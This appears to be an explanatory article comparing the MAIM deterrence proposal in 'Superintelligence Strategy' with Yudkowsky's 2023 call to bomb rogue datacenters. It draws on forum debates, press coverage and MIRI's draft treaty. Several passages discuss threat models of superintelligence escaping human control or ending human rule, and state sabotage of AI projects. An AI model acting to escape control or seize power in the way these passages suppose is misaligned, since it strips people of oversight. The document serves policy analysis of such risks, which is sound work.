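# The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and Yudkowsky's call to bomb rogue datacenters

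## What the 2023 essay and the 2025 paper say about attacking datacenters

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing to build very powerful AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that a state that tries to dominate others through AI must expect them to sabotage its project, by means ranging from spying to physical attacks on datacenters. In March 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that states should be willing to bomb a datacenter to enforce a worldwide ban on the largest AI projects. Some readers have likened the two proposals.

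The essay and the paper both concern the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Developers create an AI model through a training run, a long computation on many thousands of linked chips, mostly GPUs (chips first designed for graphics). More computing power has generally meant a more capable model, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. Few companies can make the chips, and most of the chips sit in large datacenters that satellites can see. A government that wants to stop someone else's AI project therefore has a physical target.

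### Yudkowsky's essay

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and by 2023 had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for about twenty years. He published his essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, on March 29, 2023, in reply to an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter's signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The organizers explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not asking for a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market.

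Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he did not sign the open letter calling for one. He expected that if anyone built an AI much smarter than humans under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die, because nobody knew how to make such a system care about human life. He did not think the problem was unsolvable, but the field had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half that long. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he argued that the first serious failure here would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He added that many researchers privately shared his fear but kept working because they thought others would carry on if they quit, so outsiders would have to step in.

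Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide moratorium with no end date. Governments would shut down all the large GPU clusters and all the large training runs. They would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, then lower the cap over the years, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips. No government or military would be exempt. He considered an exception for AI that does only biology, but would drop it if it complicated matters at all. States would make immediate multinational agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad, and they would track every GPU sold. Finally, he wrote that if intelligence shows a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

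The essay contains nothing more about bombing, but its next paragraph is about nuclear war. Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange," and that allied nuclear powers are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. Much of the reaction was mockery or alarm, as in Vice's headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, and some readers believed that he had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign.

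Yudkowsky answered on Twitter over the next two days that he meant conventional airstrikes, and reposted copies of the TIME essay include his answers as addenda. The nuclear risk he had in mind was that the country whose datacenter the allies destroyed might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and he thought the allies should go ahead even if it threatened to. He saw no reason to give up the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. This is consistent with the essay, which mentions airstrikes and never recommends using a nuclear weapon. A quick reader could fairly easily misunderstand it, though, because the sentence about nuclear exchange doesn't specify who would start it.

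Yudkowsky used a hypothetical to explain why he had been so blunt. Suppose Britain, the United States and China all come to believe that large training runs could kill everyone, and Russia starts building a large GPU cluster while promising nuclear retaliation against any attack on it. Given their belief, the three allies would attack anyway. If Russia expects them to back down, the result is a war that Russia could have avoided by not building. The allies should therefore announce well in advance what they will do, and Yudkowsky blamed a lack of such clarity for the outbreak of both world wars. The argument holds even if the allies are wrong about AI, as long as they hold the belief and will act on it.

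He also rejected the charge that he had called for violence. He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail, and that a treaty that works may require sanctions or even war. He had said this plainly so that honest critics could argue that a treaty was not worth it. But he distinguished lawful from unlawful force. For example, he did not endorse shooting a city councilor for enforcing zoning rules that Yudkowsky thinks are wrong. He had proposed that states, not private people, act in support of a treaty.

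Yudkowsky accepted that an alliance would be doing something extraordinary if it declared its intention to strike a country that had not signed its agreement, since most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He thought that without the strike Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait, although historians still argue about what the strike achieved. He did not expect any government to take up his plan, but offered it as a description of what survival would require. MIRI has since gone further into the details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft agreement that would halt dangerous advances and let people keep using current, safe AI.

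### The 2025 paper and MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang released *Superintelligence Strategy* on March 5, 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They wrote the paper in the language of national security and modeled it on Cold War nuclear strategy.

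Hendrycks and colleagues regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military invention. A state that had it alone might learn to find every hidden nuclear submarine, or build a missile defense good enough to stop any retaliation, and its rivals' nuclear weapons would then no longer protect them. They call this position a strategic monopoly. A rival watching such a project near completion would be at the builders' mercy if they kept control of their AI, and in danger along with everyone else if they lost it. Since both outcomes threaten its survival, the rival has a motive to stop the project without first settling which is more likely. Even a government that thinks fears of runaway AI are nonsense would have reason to prevent another state's strategic monopoly.

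The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither attacks because doing so would be suicidal. MAIM applies this threat to AI projects. A state gains nothing from racing toward a monopoly if its rivals will wreck the project before it is finished, and a state that understands this should not race. One difference is that nuclear retaliation follows an attack, while the sabotage in MAIM comes before the project has harmed anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as a second vulnerability that the great powers share, and do not expect it to replace MAD.

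*Superintelligence Strategy* also maintains that the great powers are already in a MAIM situation, whether or not anyone has adopted it as a policy, because datacenters are so hard to protect. According to the paper, no current defense can shield an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies, hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it. The argument therefore relies partly on missiles, even though the paper's hope is that nobody will fire them.

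The ways of disabling a rival's project form an escalation ladder, a list of hostile steps from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Espionage, by which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work. The historical comparison is Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment.
3. Overt cyberattacks on datacenters or their power supply, which the victim can see.
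4. Kinetic attacks, meaning physical destruction, on datacenters or the power plants that serve them.
5. Broader hostilities, such as attacks on many datacenters at once or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Bombing a datacenter is the fourth step of five. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if the milder measures fail, "some leaders may contemplate" such attacks, on the grounds that letting one actor risk dominating or destroying the world is worse, "though kinetic attacks are likely unnecessary." This is worded as a prediction about what leaders might consider, with the opinion that they will probably not need to attack physically. The paper later suggests that states improve their cyberattacks to avoid resorting to physical ones, but its abstract still mentions "potential kinetic strikes on datacenters."

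The wording on sabotage in general changed slightly after the paper's release. In the executive summary that Hendrycks circulated in March, states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects." In the revised version that Hendrycks and colleagues posted on April 14, the same states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence." The revision describes threatening sabotage instead of carrying it out, and it narrows the target from competing projects to destabilizing ones, those that rivals see as a bid for dominance or as likely to escape control. The revised abstract, however, still has rivals responding to a bid for dominance with "preventive sabotage."

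On this view, MAIM exists by default but needs maintenance, as MAD did. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying datacenters. They also want states to explain the escalation ladder to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and to build large datacenters far from cities. Rivals would inspect one another's facilities, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies. Inspections would help spare datacenters that only run consumer services. The standoff might postpone superintelligence, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend it to last for decades. States that want the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspection,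 because it lowers the risk of attack.

### Four strategies, and the case against a moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM after criticizing three existing strategies. The first is a hands-off strategy, in which governments leave AI developers alone, let chip makers sell to anyone who can pay, and welcome the open release of powerful models. Its supporters believe that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss the strategy as neither credible nor coherent for national security.

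Under the monopoly strategy, one project takes the lead and keeps it. The best-known version comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and would have the United States start a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites would easily spot such a site, and that China would not wait for the United States to dictate terms or cause an accident. A project meant to make the country secure would therefore invite an attack. They also mention a gentler variant, an international consortium like the physics laboratory CERN, but say policymakers have shown less interest in it.

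The 2025 paper's case against a moratorium is the part that matters most for the comparison with Yudkowsky. Supporters of a moratorium would stop AI development either immediately or when tests reveal a hazardous ability, such as hacking or acting autonomously. Hendrycks and colleagues object that militaries want exactly those abilities, so they will not hold back because a rival promises to. Neither side could verify that the other was complying with a treaty, so each would suspect secret work and continue its own. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. However, they are rejecting what they call a voluntary moratorium, and Yudkowsky's was never voluntary for the countries outside it. He had also made their point about force himself in 2023. The verification problem does apply to his plan, which relies on chip tracking and intelligence reports without explaining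 how governments would make either reliable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends a multipolar approach, in which several powers go on developing AI and none achieves a monopoly. MAIM provides the deterrence, and two other pillars support it. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means building up a country's economy and armed forces through AI, including by making chips at home.

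Hendrycks and Schmidt, without Wang, also wrote a short version for TIME, which had published Yudkowsky's essay. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* appeared on March 6, 2025, and is more openly advice to one government. They wrote that the United States must make clear that any destabilizing AI project by a rival "will provoke retaliation." They asked readers to imagine China on the verge of superintelligence and Washington threatening sabotage in response, and said that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin could be expected to do the same if the positions were reversed. The sabotage in their example consists of cyberattacks on datacenters, and physical strikes are not mentioned.

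## Who compared the two, and what they used the comparison for

Yudkowsky's essay was poorly received in 2023. Vice reported in a headline that he preferred nuclear war to advanced AI, when he was willing to risk such a war but did not want one. The essay also came up at a White House press briefing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum shared a clip of the briefing under *Pausing AI developments isn't enough. We need to shut it all*, a post about the essay, and compared the briefing to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials dismiss astronomers' warnings about a comet.

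One critic on the same forum made a more serious objection, accepting that the plan might make sense to someone as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky but arguing that a nuclear power would almost never give in to such an ultimatum. People who recalled the episode two years later, though, mostly remembered the ridicule, and this shaped how some of them read *Superintelligence Strategy*.

### The LessWrong discussion

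Hendrycks announced the paper in March 2025 on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded and whose members have long argued about AI risk. He posted the executive summary with some extra commentary for these readers. Neither the summary nor the commentary mentions Yudkowsky, airstrikes or missiles. The summary refers only to "physical damage that disables AI infrastructure." Readers brought up Yudkowsky's 2023 essay, and their exchange is the fullest comparison of the two proposals from 2025.

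The discussion began with the notice that promoted the post to LessWrong's curated list, a selection of posts that the site recommends. The notice's writer had "pretty substantial critiques" of the paper, mainly that Hendrycks and colleagues kept describing things they wanted to happen as bound to happen, which looked to the writer like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the writer also praised the paper for saying openly what others had left unsaid, especially for listing conventional missile attacks among the ways to sabotage a datacenter. The notice did not mention Yudkowsky, but LessWrong readers probably knew that he had raised the subject before.

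A user called davekasten replied that the AI policy community and the national security community seemed to follow different rules. American security policymakers have already said that they might answer some cyberattacks with physical force, but people in AI policy seemed to have ruled out such responses without quite deciding to. davekasten was not eager for military action, and added that any day American troops go into combat is a bad day.

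The next reply attributed the silence to fear of gaffes. On this account, people who work on catastrophic AI risk try to identify which opinions are currently respectable and stay close to them, because they don't expect a reward for consistent honesty. Many would admit, if pressed, that physical force could be appropriate in some AI scenarios, but they avoid bringing it up because their colleagues would think them irresponsible.

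This puzzled a participant who worked in Washington policy, where the gaffe would be to call something a major national security threat and then insist that the military could never be used against it. Another commenter replied that people had seen Yudkowsky mocked and assumed they would be too. This commenter had met people who considered Yudkowsky's mention of physical force one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, and who cited mocking Twitter threads as proof.

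The commenter used the comparison to defend Yudkowsky's frankness. If a paper co-written by a former chief executive of Google can list attacks on datacenters, then perhaps the subject was never as taboo as AI policy people believed, and they drew the wrong lesson from 2023. That may be right, but the evidence is one person's account of some conversations, and the commenter presented the causal claim as a guess. Critics also had more to object to than the airstrike. Yudkowsky had written that everyone on Earth would die and that preventing this mattered more than preventing a nuclear war. A writer who had proposed strikes on datacenters in the dry language of a defense ministry might have been mocked less, so the mockery doesn't show that mentioning force was the mistake.

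Another commenter made roughly this point, after first correcting davekasten: Yudkowsky wanted to strike a datacenter for breaking the moratorium, before it did any damage, not in retaliation for a cyberattack. MAIM's sabotage is also preemptive, so a policy of answering cyberattacks with force is not much of a precedent for either proposal.

The same commenter then made the most direct comparison in the discussion. "If you zoom out several layers of abstraction," the commenter wrote, Yudkowsky's proposal is "not too different" from the paper's escalation ladder. The qualification is a large one. At that height, the two have in common that a state finds out about a dangerous AI project abroad and is prepared to destroy the hardware. The commenter was in any case more interested in what Yudkowsky had left out. He had no ladder, and nothing else to convince a neutral reader that he knew how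 large an undertaking this would be. The comment lists questions that he should have taken up:

- How would states reach an international agreement?
- How would they track all the chips?
- What would stop people from building very powerful AI as the computing power it requires falls?
- What about the benefits of AI that everyone would give up?
- How sure could anyone be of catching a cheat?

This criticism is a little hard on Yudkowsky, who called for international agreements, chip tracking and a falling cap on computing power. But it is fair about detection, because he didn't explain how governments would carry out any of these measures, while Hendrycks and colleagues at least propose some methods of inspection.

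The commenter also complained that Yudkowsky gave people in government an argument from first principles, which most had neither the time nor the inclination to assess. In the commenter's view, very few of them saw advanced AI as a national security threat in 2023, and they needed concrete evidence or the word of experts. Another complaint was that Yudkowsky was too confident. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, or even 50%, faces a very different strategic problem from someone who considers it nearly certain. The commenter thought that even a person with Yudkowsky's views would do better to test AI systems for dangerous behavior, use the results to persuade technical experts, and then use their agreement to change policy.

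Still, the commenter was glad enough that Yudkowsky had written the essay, as a last desperate attempt to reach the public. At the time, the commenter and others had worried that it would discredit AI safety. By 2025 so many people were voicing concern about AI that each could say they disagreed with the others, and no one needed to be able to block what others published. So the comparison was partly meant to show Yudkowsky's supporters how he might have done it better, with the 2025 paper as the example.

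### MAIM as an advance on airstrikes

Another commenter used the comparison to praise the paper while rejecting its premises. This commenter believed that an AI would win any AI race between America and China, because superintelligence would end human rule whichever country built it. The commenter thought no standoff between governments would change that, and that the only remedy was to work out publicly how to make a superintelligence that treats people well even when nobody controls it. But the idea of a cyber war against AI infrastructure was new to the commenter, who called it "a step up in sophistication from 'air strikes against data centers'" and thought it would be far less destructive than nuclear war.

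The commenter didn't name Yudkowsky, but the quoted phrase is close to his proposal, and on LessWrong it would be odd to mean anyone else. The commenter's praise depends on reading MAIM as a plan for cyber war, but its escalation ladder also includes bombing. Another participant doubted that cyberattacks would be enough, because they can't reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks and there are dozens of major datacenter campuses run by several fairly independent companies. This participant thought it misleading for Hendrycks and colleagues to use cyberattacks as their central example, and pointed out that they list other kinds of attack. If that is right, MAIM relies more on physical destruction than the first commenter supposed, and is less of an improvement on Yudkowsky's proposal.

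Other readers saw the paper's reasoning about motives as an advance. One LessWrong commenter considered it a big selling point that a government need only believe superintelligence is possible, not that it would be hard to control. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, likewise stressed that the imminent arrival of superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone who was not developing it, even if it posed no danger to humanity, an assumption thezvi considers very wrong. Neither writer was comparing the paper with the 2023 essay on this point, but it bears directly on the complaint that Yudkowsky had failed to meet officials halfway. His case for airstrikes depends on convincing officials that AI could kill everyone, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues can also appeal to those who worry only about China.

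These exchanges were a small part of the discussion. Most commenters never mentioned Yudkowsky and argued about whether MAIM would work, for example whether a state could hide its datacenter underground or how a state would know that a rival was close to superintelligence.

### MAIM as a "Hot War"

No opponent of MAIM appears to have used Yudkowsky against it by calling the paper a respectable version of his call to bomb datacenters. The closest is *A pragmatic path to doom*, a LessWrong post by a user called mr beastly, which attacks MAIM as warlike but never mentions Yudkowsky.

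mr beastly copied out the rungs of the escalation ladder, from espionage to threats against targets unrelated to AI, and asked whether this wasn't simply a violent "Hot War." Hendrycks and colleagues call that situation the default, while they dismiss a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan." To mr beastly the moratorium sounded like a peaceful, diplomatic solution, a "Cold War" by comparison, and prominent people in AI ought to be arguing for it. The post proposes a complete pause unless experts put the risk of extinction below three in a million, a threshold it associates with the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb. mr beastly thought many AI researchers would put the actual risk at 5 to 20%.

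The post also criticizes Hendrycks's interview with Robert Wright on the *Nonzero* podcast. Hendrycks said that he did not consider the paper very hawkish, since it partly makes fun of attempts to take over the world by building a superintelligence, and that he was not advocating trying to topple China's government. Wright thought the policies Hendrycks favored might still amount to crushing one of the superpowers. He raised an alternative, which he traced to a 2023 article by Mustafa Suleyman and Ian Bremmer, in which the United States and China would jointly coerce or encourage other countries to comply. This is closer to Yudkowsky's alliance than anything in MAIM is, but mr beastly welcomed it as diplomacy.

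Part of mr beastly's complaint misses the purpose of deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues list hostile acts as threats, not as events in a war already under way. But the executive summary Hendrycks had posted made this easy to misread, because its wording on sabotage left the threat implicit.

The bigger difficulty is that the contrast between a violent MAIM and a peaceful moratorium holds only if nobody enforces the moratorium by force, and Yudkowsky's would have relied on airstrikes. In the post, mr beastly conceded that individual countries would have strong incentives to break a moratorium, but thought diplomacy was still worth trying. If the post had included the 2023 essay, mr beastly would have had to explain why bombing a datacenter counts as a hot war under MAIM but not under a treaty. The post is evidence that some readers found MAIM alarming, but it doesn't liken MAIM to Yudkowsky's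 proposal.

### How common the comparison was

Explicit comparisons from 2025 appear to be few. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics and the technology site Gizmodo both covered the MAIM paper without mentioning Yudkowsky. Hendrycks's LessWrong announcement neither distances MAIM from Yudkowsky's essay nor acknowledges a debt to it. In September 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replied to critics and introduced MAIM to a wider audience. It opens with the claim that capable nations would likely threaten to sabotage any AI project that endangered their survival, which again presents sabotage as something to expect from states rather than as a proposal someone had already made.

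Most of the people who made the comparison therefore already knew the 2023 essay well and had opinions about its effect on their field. The LessWrong discussion helps show how AI safety circles remembered the essay, but it is weak evidence about anyone else. Someone with a background in nuclear strategy would more naturally have compared the paper with mutual assured destruction, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

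### The 2026 report on Chinese datacenters

Yudkowsky's line came up again in September 2026, this time in the press and in connection with a report on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would mean for competition between the United States and China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published the report on August 27. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration who helps run the center's Indo-Pacific program, wrote it. AGI usually means AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence.

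Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, covered the report for the technology site Futurism, relying on an account in the *South China Morning Post*. He summed up the idea as bombing China's datacenters "to smithereens." He noted that Stokes was not the first to suggest bombing to stop powerful AI, and quoted Yudkowsky's phrase about destroying a rogue datacenter by airstrike. Wilkins thus presented Yudkowsky's 2023 essay as a precedent for Stokes and did not compare it with MAIM by name, but Stokes's scenario looks much like MAIM. Wilkins quoted him on a "laggard state" that tries to sabotage the leading state's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack, which Stokes thought might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and then on the possibility of bombing.

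A week later, TechRadar ran the story as *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026). Its headline attributed the instruction to bomb directly to the former official, whereas Wilkins's headline had said only that it was time to consider strikes. Vice had treated Yudkowsky similarly in 2023. The subject had become less hypothetical since then, because Iran had bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

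The report's recommendation is milder than either headline. In the executive summary of CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes advises the government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The summary doesn't mention strikes. Its other recommendations include diplomatic channels with China, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes declines to judge whether AGI will arrive and asks what would follow if it did, although Wilkins wrote that he assumes it is inevitable. He also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. That argument weakens one of the main motives for sabotage in MAIM, the fear that the first state to get superintelligence will have a strategic monopoly.

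One reader, commenting on a repost of Wilkins's article, went further and called the whole story propaganda. The reader had searched the report for the article's quotations, including "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions," and found none of them, nor the words "bombing" and "espionage." The summary and introduction on the CNAS website contain neither word. At least one of the disputed quotations, about how policymakers once learned to reason from the science of nuclear weapons to policy, would not be in the report because Stokes said it at an online event on September 3. Wilkins combined it with the written material.

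Journalists probably did not invent the discussion of strikes, however. According to the *South China Morning Post*, Stokes wrote that the government should consider preventive strikes if China came close to AGI first, and that agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit and with which weapons. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes the report as calling preventive strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. A journalist trying to portray Stokes as a warmonger would be unlikely to make up that warning. More probably, the reader searched only the web page, and the passages on strikes are in the body of the report.

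The same reader objected to the use of Yudkowsky's line, and this objection was sound. Yudkowsky had not directed it at China or any other country. He wanted the same ban for everyone, whereas Stokes was asking how the United States might stop one rival from getting ahead.

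## How the two proposals differ in purpose, trigger and authority

Yudkowsky wanted a single ban covering every country until someone knew how to build superintelligence safely, because he thought it would otherwise kill its builders along with everyone else. In TIME he called it a technology "which can have no true owner" and wrote that if the ban started with the United States, China would have to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

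Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent any one state from gaining superintelligence alone. AI development continues under MAIM, and they write of their whole strategy, "These measures do not halt but stabilize progress." They describe how superintelligence might eventually be developed during a period of economic growth and better relations. The powers would jointly supervise a slow "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human help, each generation designing the next. They would accept very little risk and negotiate how to share the benefits. In a table of AI policies grouped by level of control, Hendrycks and colleagues list a pause under high control and MAIM under medium, and they recommend the medium option on every row.

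The two sides disagree less about the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues fear domination by a rival, but they also think that if people start a recursion at full speed, losing control of it is "highly likely and the default." They would like states to accept a risk of only about three in a million, which would rule out much of what Yudkowsky wants to rule out. Yudkowsky thought no state could control a superintelligence well enough to dominate anyone with it, and he wanted governments to make clear that anyone talking of arms races is a fool. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments are already in an arms race.

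### What sets off an attack

Yudkowsky's trigger is a GPU cluster in a country outside the agreement, so nobody has to judge what the builders intend or how well they control their AI. He left the rule unfinished, giving no figure for the size of the cluster or the cap on computing power. With those figures, a government would know beforehand whether it was breaking the rule. The drawback is that the rule also applies to harmless clusters.

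Under MAIM, the trigger is a rival's judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage of its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk." They don't say how large or capable a project must be to count as destabilizing, and they list defining thresholds among the problems states will have to keep working on.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* why this could be a weakness. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas a country could enlarge its training runs gradually and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. He also gives two replies. The first is that an unclear threshold can still deter. It is unclear exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is still more cautious than it would be if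 nobody ever responded. The second is that a rival that begins with mild sabotage shows the country building the AI where the rival's limits are.

The second reply fits poorly with the 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which recommends cyberattacks partly because training runs often fail on their own, making sabotage easy to hide. A victim that mistakes the sabotage for a bug has received no warning.

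### Who may attack, and with what

Yudkowsky imagined allied countries acting under an agreement that had already shut down their own large clusters. MAIM needs no agreement, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider it an advantage that the standoff works "without lengthy treaty negotiations," as long as states recognize the situation they are in. Each state decides for itself whether a rival's project threatens it, and its rivals may judge its own projects the same way.

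This difference might seem academic to a country outside the agreement, which never gave the alliance any authority and would have its datacenter destroyed by foreign aircraft either way. Yudkowsky answered that his plan was extraordinary, but that one requiring every country's consent would be impossible. The agreement does change the position of the attackers, because they have given up what they forbid to others. Under MAIM, a state could sabotage its rival and continue its own project. Delaney thinks this would probably make the victim escalate. He expects that a China worried enough to attack American AI projects would also limit its own in exchange for American restraint. If he is right, MAIM could lead to the kind of mutual limits that Yudkowsky's plan begins with.

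The airstrike is the only enforcement measure in the original TIME essay. Yudkowsky mentioned sanctions in his reply to critics the next day, but never said what governments should try first. The 2025 paper puts physical attacks fourth on its escalation ladder. The fifth step includes threats against targets unrelated to AI, which goes further than Yudkowsky, who accepted a risk of nuclear retaliation but named only datacenters as targets.

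### Whether the 2025 paper only describes MAIM

Delaney distinguishes descriptive MAIM, the prediction that threats or acts of sabotage will keep any one country from developing superintelligence alone, from normative MAIM, the view that such a standoff is the safest likely route to superintelligence and people should try to bring it about. Delaney writes that the original paper defended both. If that is right, it is harder to defend the paper against the comparison by saying that Yudkowsky recommended airstrikes, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues only predicted that some leaders "may contemplate" them.

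Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to expand their stock of cyberattacks, and they write that "each side's readiness to maim must be common knowledge." A government can't follow that advice without preparing attacks. They never advise anyone to carry out physical strikes, but they include "possible kinetic strikes" on the escalation ladder that rivals should explain to one another. A threat that nobody expects a state to carry out doesn't deter anyone, so they recommend, at the least, that states let each other know such strikes are possible.

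How much MAIM differs from recommending a strike depends on how one judges threats. In his reply to critics, Yudkowsky wrote that threatening force and then not having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it. By that standard the two proposals are close. But he conceded that George Orwell would probably have cared more about how many people actually died, and that Orwell had a point. By Orwell's standard, a threat that works is far better than an airstrike, and this applies to Yudkowsky's proposal too, since he also hoped the threat would make a strike unnecessary.

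The prediction is less secure than the paper suggests. Delaney divides it into three steps, with the United States as the builder and China as the saboteur, and gives his own probability for each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
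3. If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The three inputs are one researcher's guesses, and he treats the steps as largely independent. But if the answer is anywhere near 25%, MAIM is not the default that Hendrycks and colleagues say it is, and states would have to bring it about by following the paper's advice. The paper would then be more a recommendation than a prediction. Yudkowsky's essay only recommended a policy, and he expected governments to ignore it.

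### Rogue actors and rogue datacenters

The two texts use "rogue" for different things. Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states." They consider such actors too unpredictable to deter, so they want to keep advanced chips away from them. Sellers would need licenses, officials would check in person that chips were where the buyer said, and chips could disable themselves after crossing a forbidden border. MAIM is meant to deter the great powers, which the paper treats as rational.

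Yudkowsky calls a datacenter "rogue" if it breaks the moratorium, whoever owns it. In his example, the owner is Russia, a nuclear power. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "rogue" mostly in passages about terrorism and chip smuggling. It discusses its counterpart to his airstrikes in passages about destabilizing projects, which may belong to the United States or China.

### Four invented cases

The cases below are made up, as illustrations of how the two schemes would work.

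Suppose there is no treaty, and a great power announces the largest training run in history. In this case MAIM leaves more room for force than Yudkowsky's proposal. Under MAIM, rivals may start sabotaging the run at once if they see it as a bid for dominance or as likely to escape control. Yudkowsky's essay calls for an agreement as fast as possible, and it proposes airstrikes only once that agreement exists, against countries outside it. Governments that thought the run could kill everyone might not wait for signatures, and his reasoning would give them little reason to wait, but he did not propose a strike in this situation.

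Suppose a moratorium is in force, and a country that never joined builds a cluster of 50,000 GPUs to run chatbots for banks and shops. Yudkowsky would want member countries to be willing to bomb it. He made no exception for commercial use, and the owner could later use the same chips for a forbidden training run. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to leave such a datacenter alone, and inspections would let its owner show it was harmless. If the owner kept inspectors out, rivals would have only their spies, and the cluster would be in more danger.

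In the third case, a great power has learned to control superintelligence, can prove it, and intends to use it to dominate everyone else. MAIM is designed for this situation, and the proof would strengthen its case for an attack, because rivals would have more to fear from an AI that did what its owner wanted. Yudkowsky's scheme would also allow an attack, since his cap exempts no government. But the proof would remove his main reason for one, which is that nobody could control such an AI.

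Finally, a terrorist group smuggles several thousand advanced chips into a warehouse. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a failure of nonproliferation, and threatening to sabotage the group's project would probably not stop it. A government might destroy the warehouse, but that would not be mutual deterrence. Yudkowsky did not discuss terrorists, but his rule applies regardless of who owns the chips. In a country that had joined the agreement, the police could close the site. Elsewhere, member countries could bomb it if the local government did nothing.

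### The 2025 book and MIRI's draft agreement

Yudkowsky restated his position in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with MIRI president Nate Soares. They argue for an international treaty against all work that could produce superintelligence. Nobody could own more than eight of 2024's most advanced GPUs without international monitoring, and countries would have to be prepared to bomb unregistered datacenters even at the risk of nuclear war.

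Soares repeated this in an interview for The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*. He said that if diplomacy failed, states should be prepared as a last resort to bomb datacenters, even those of a nuclear-armed rogue state. "You have to, because otherwise you die… it's that big a threat," he said. The willingness to use force had not changed since 2023, but Soares explicitly put diplomacy first.

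The book's website also has a treaty text. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* introduces it as a preliminary proposal by the institute's technical governance team, and mentions that members of Congress had asked for concrete ideas. The version that Scher and colleagues released in November 2025 gives the figures that Yudkowsky's essay lacked. It forbids training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Countries would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility.

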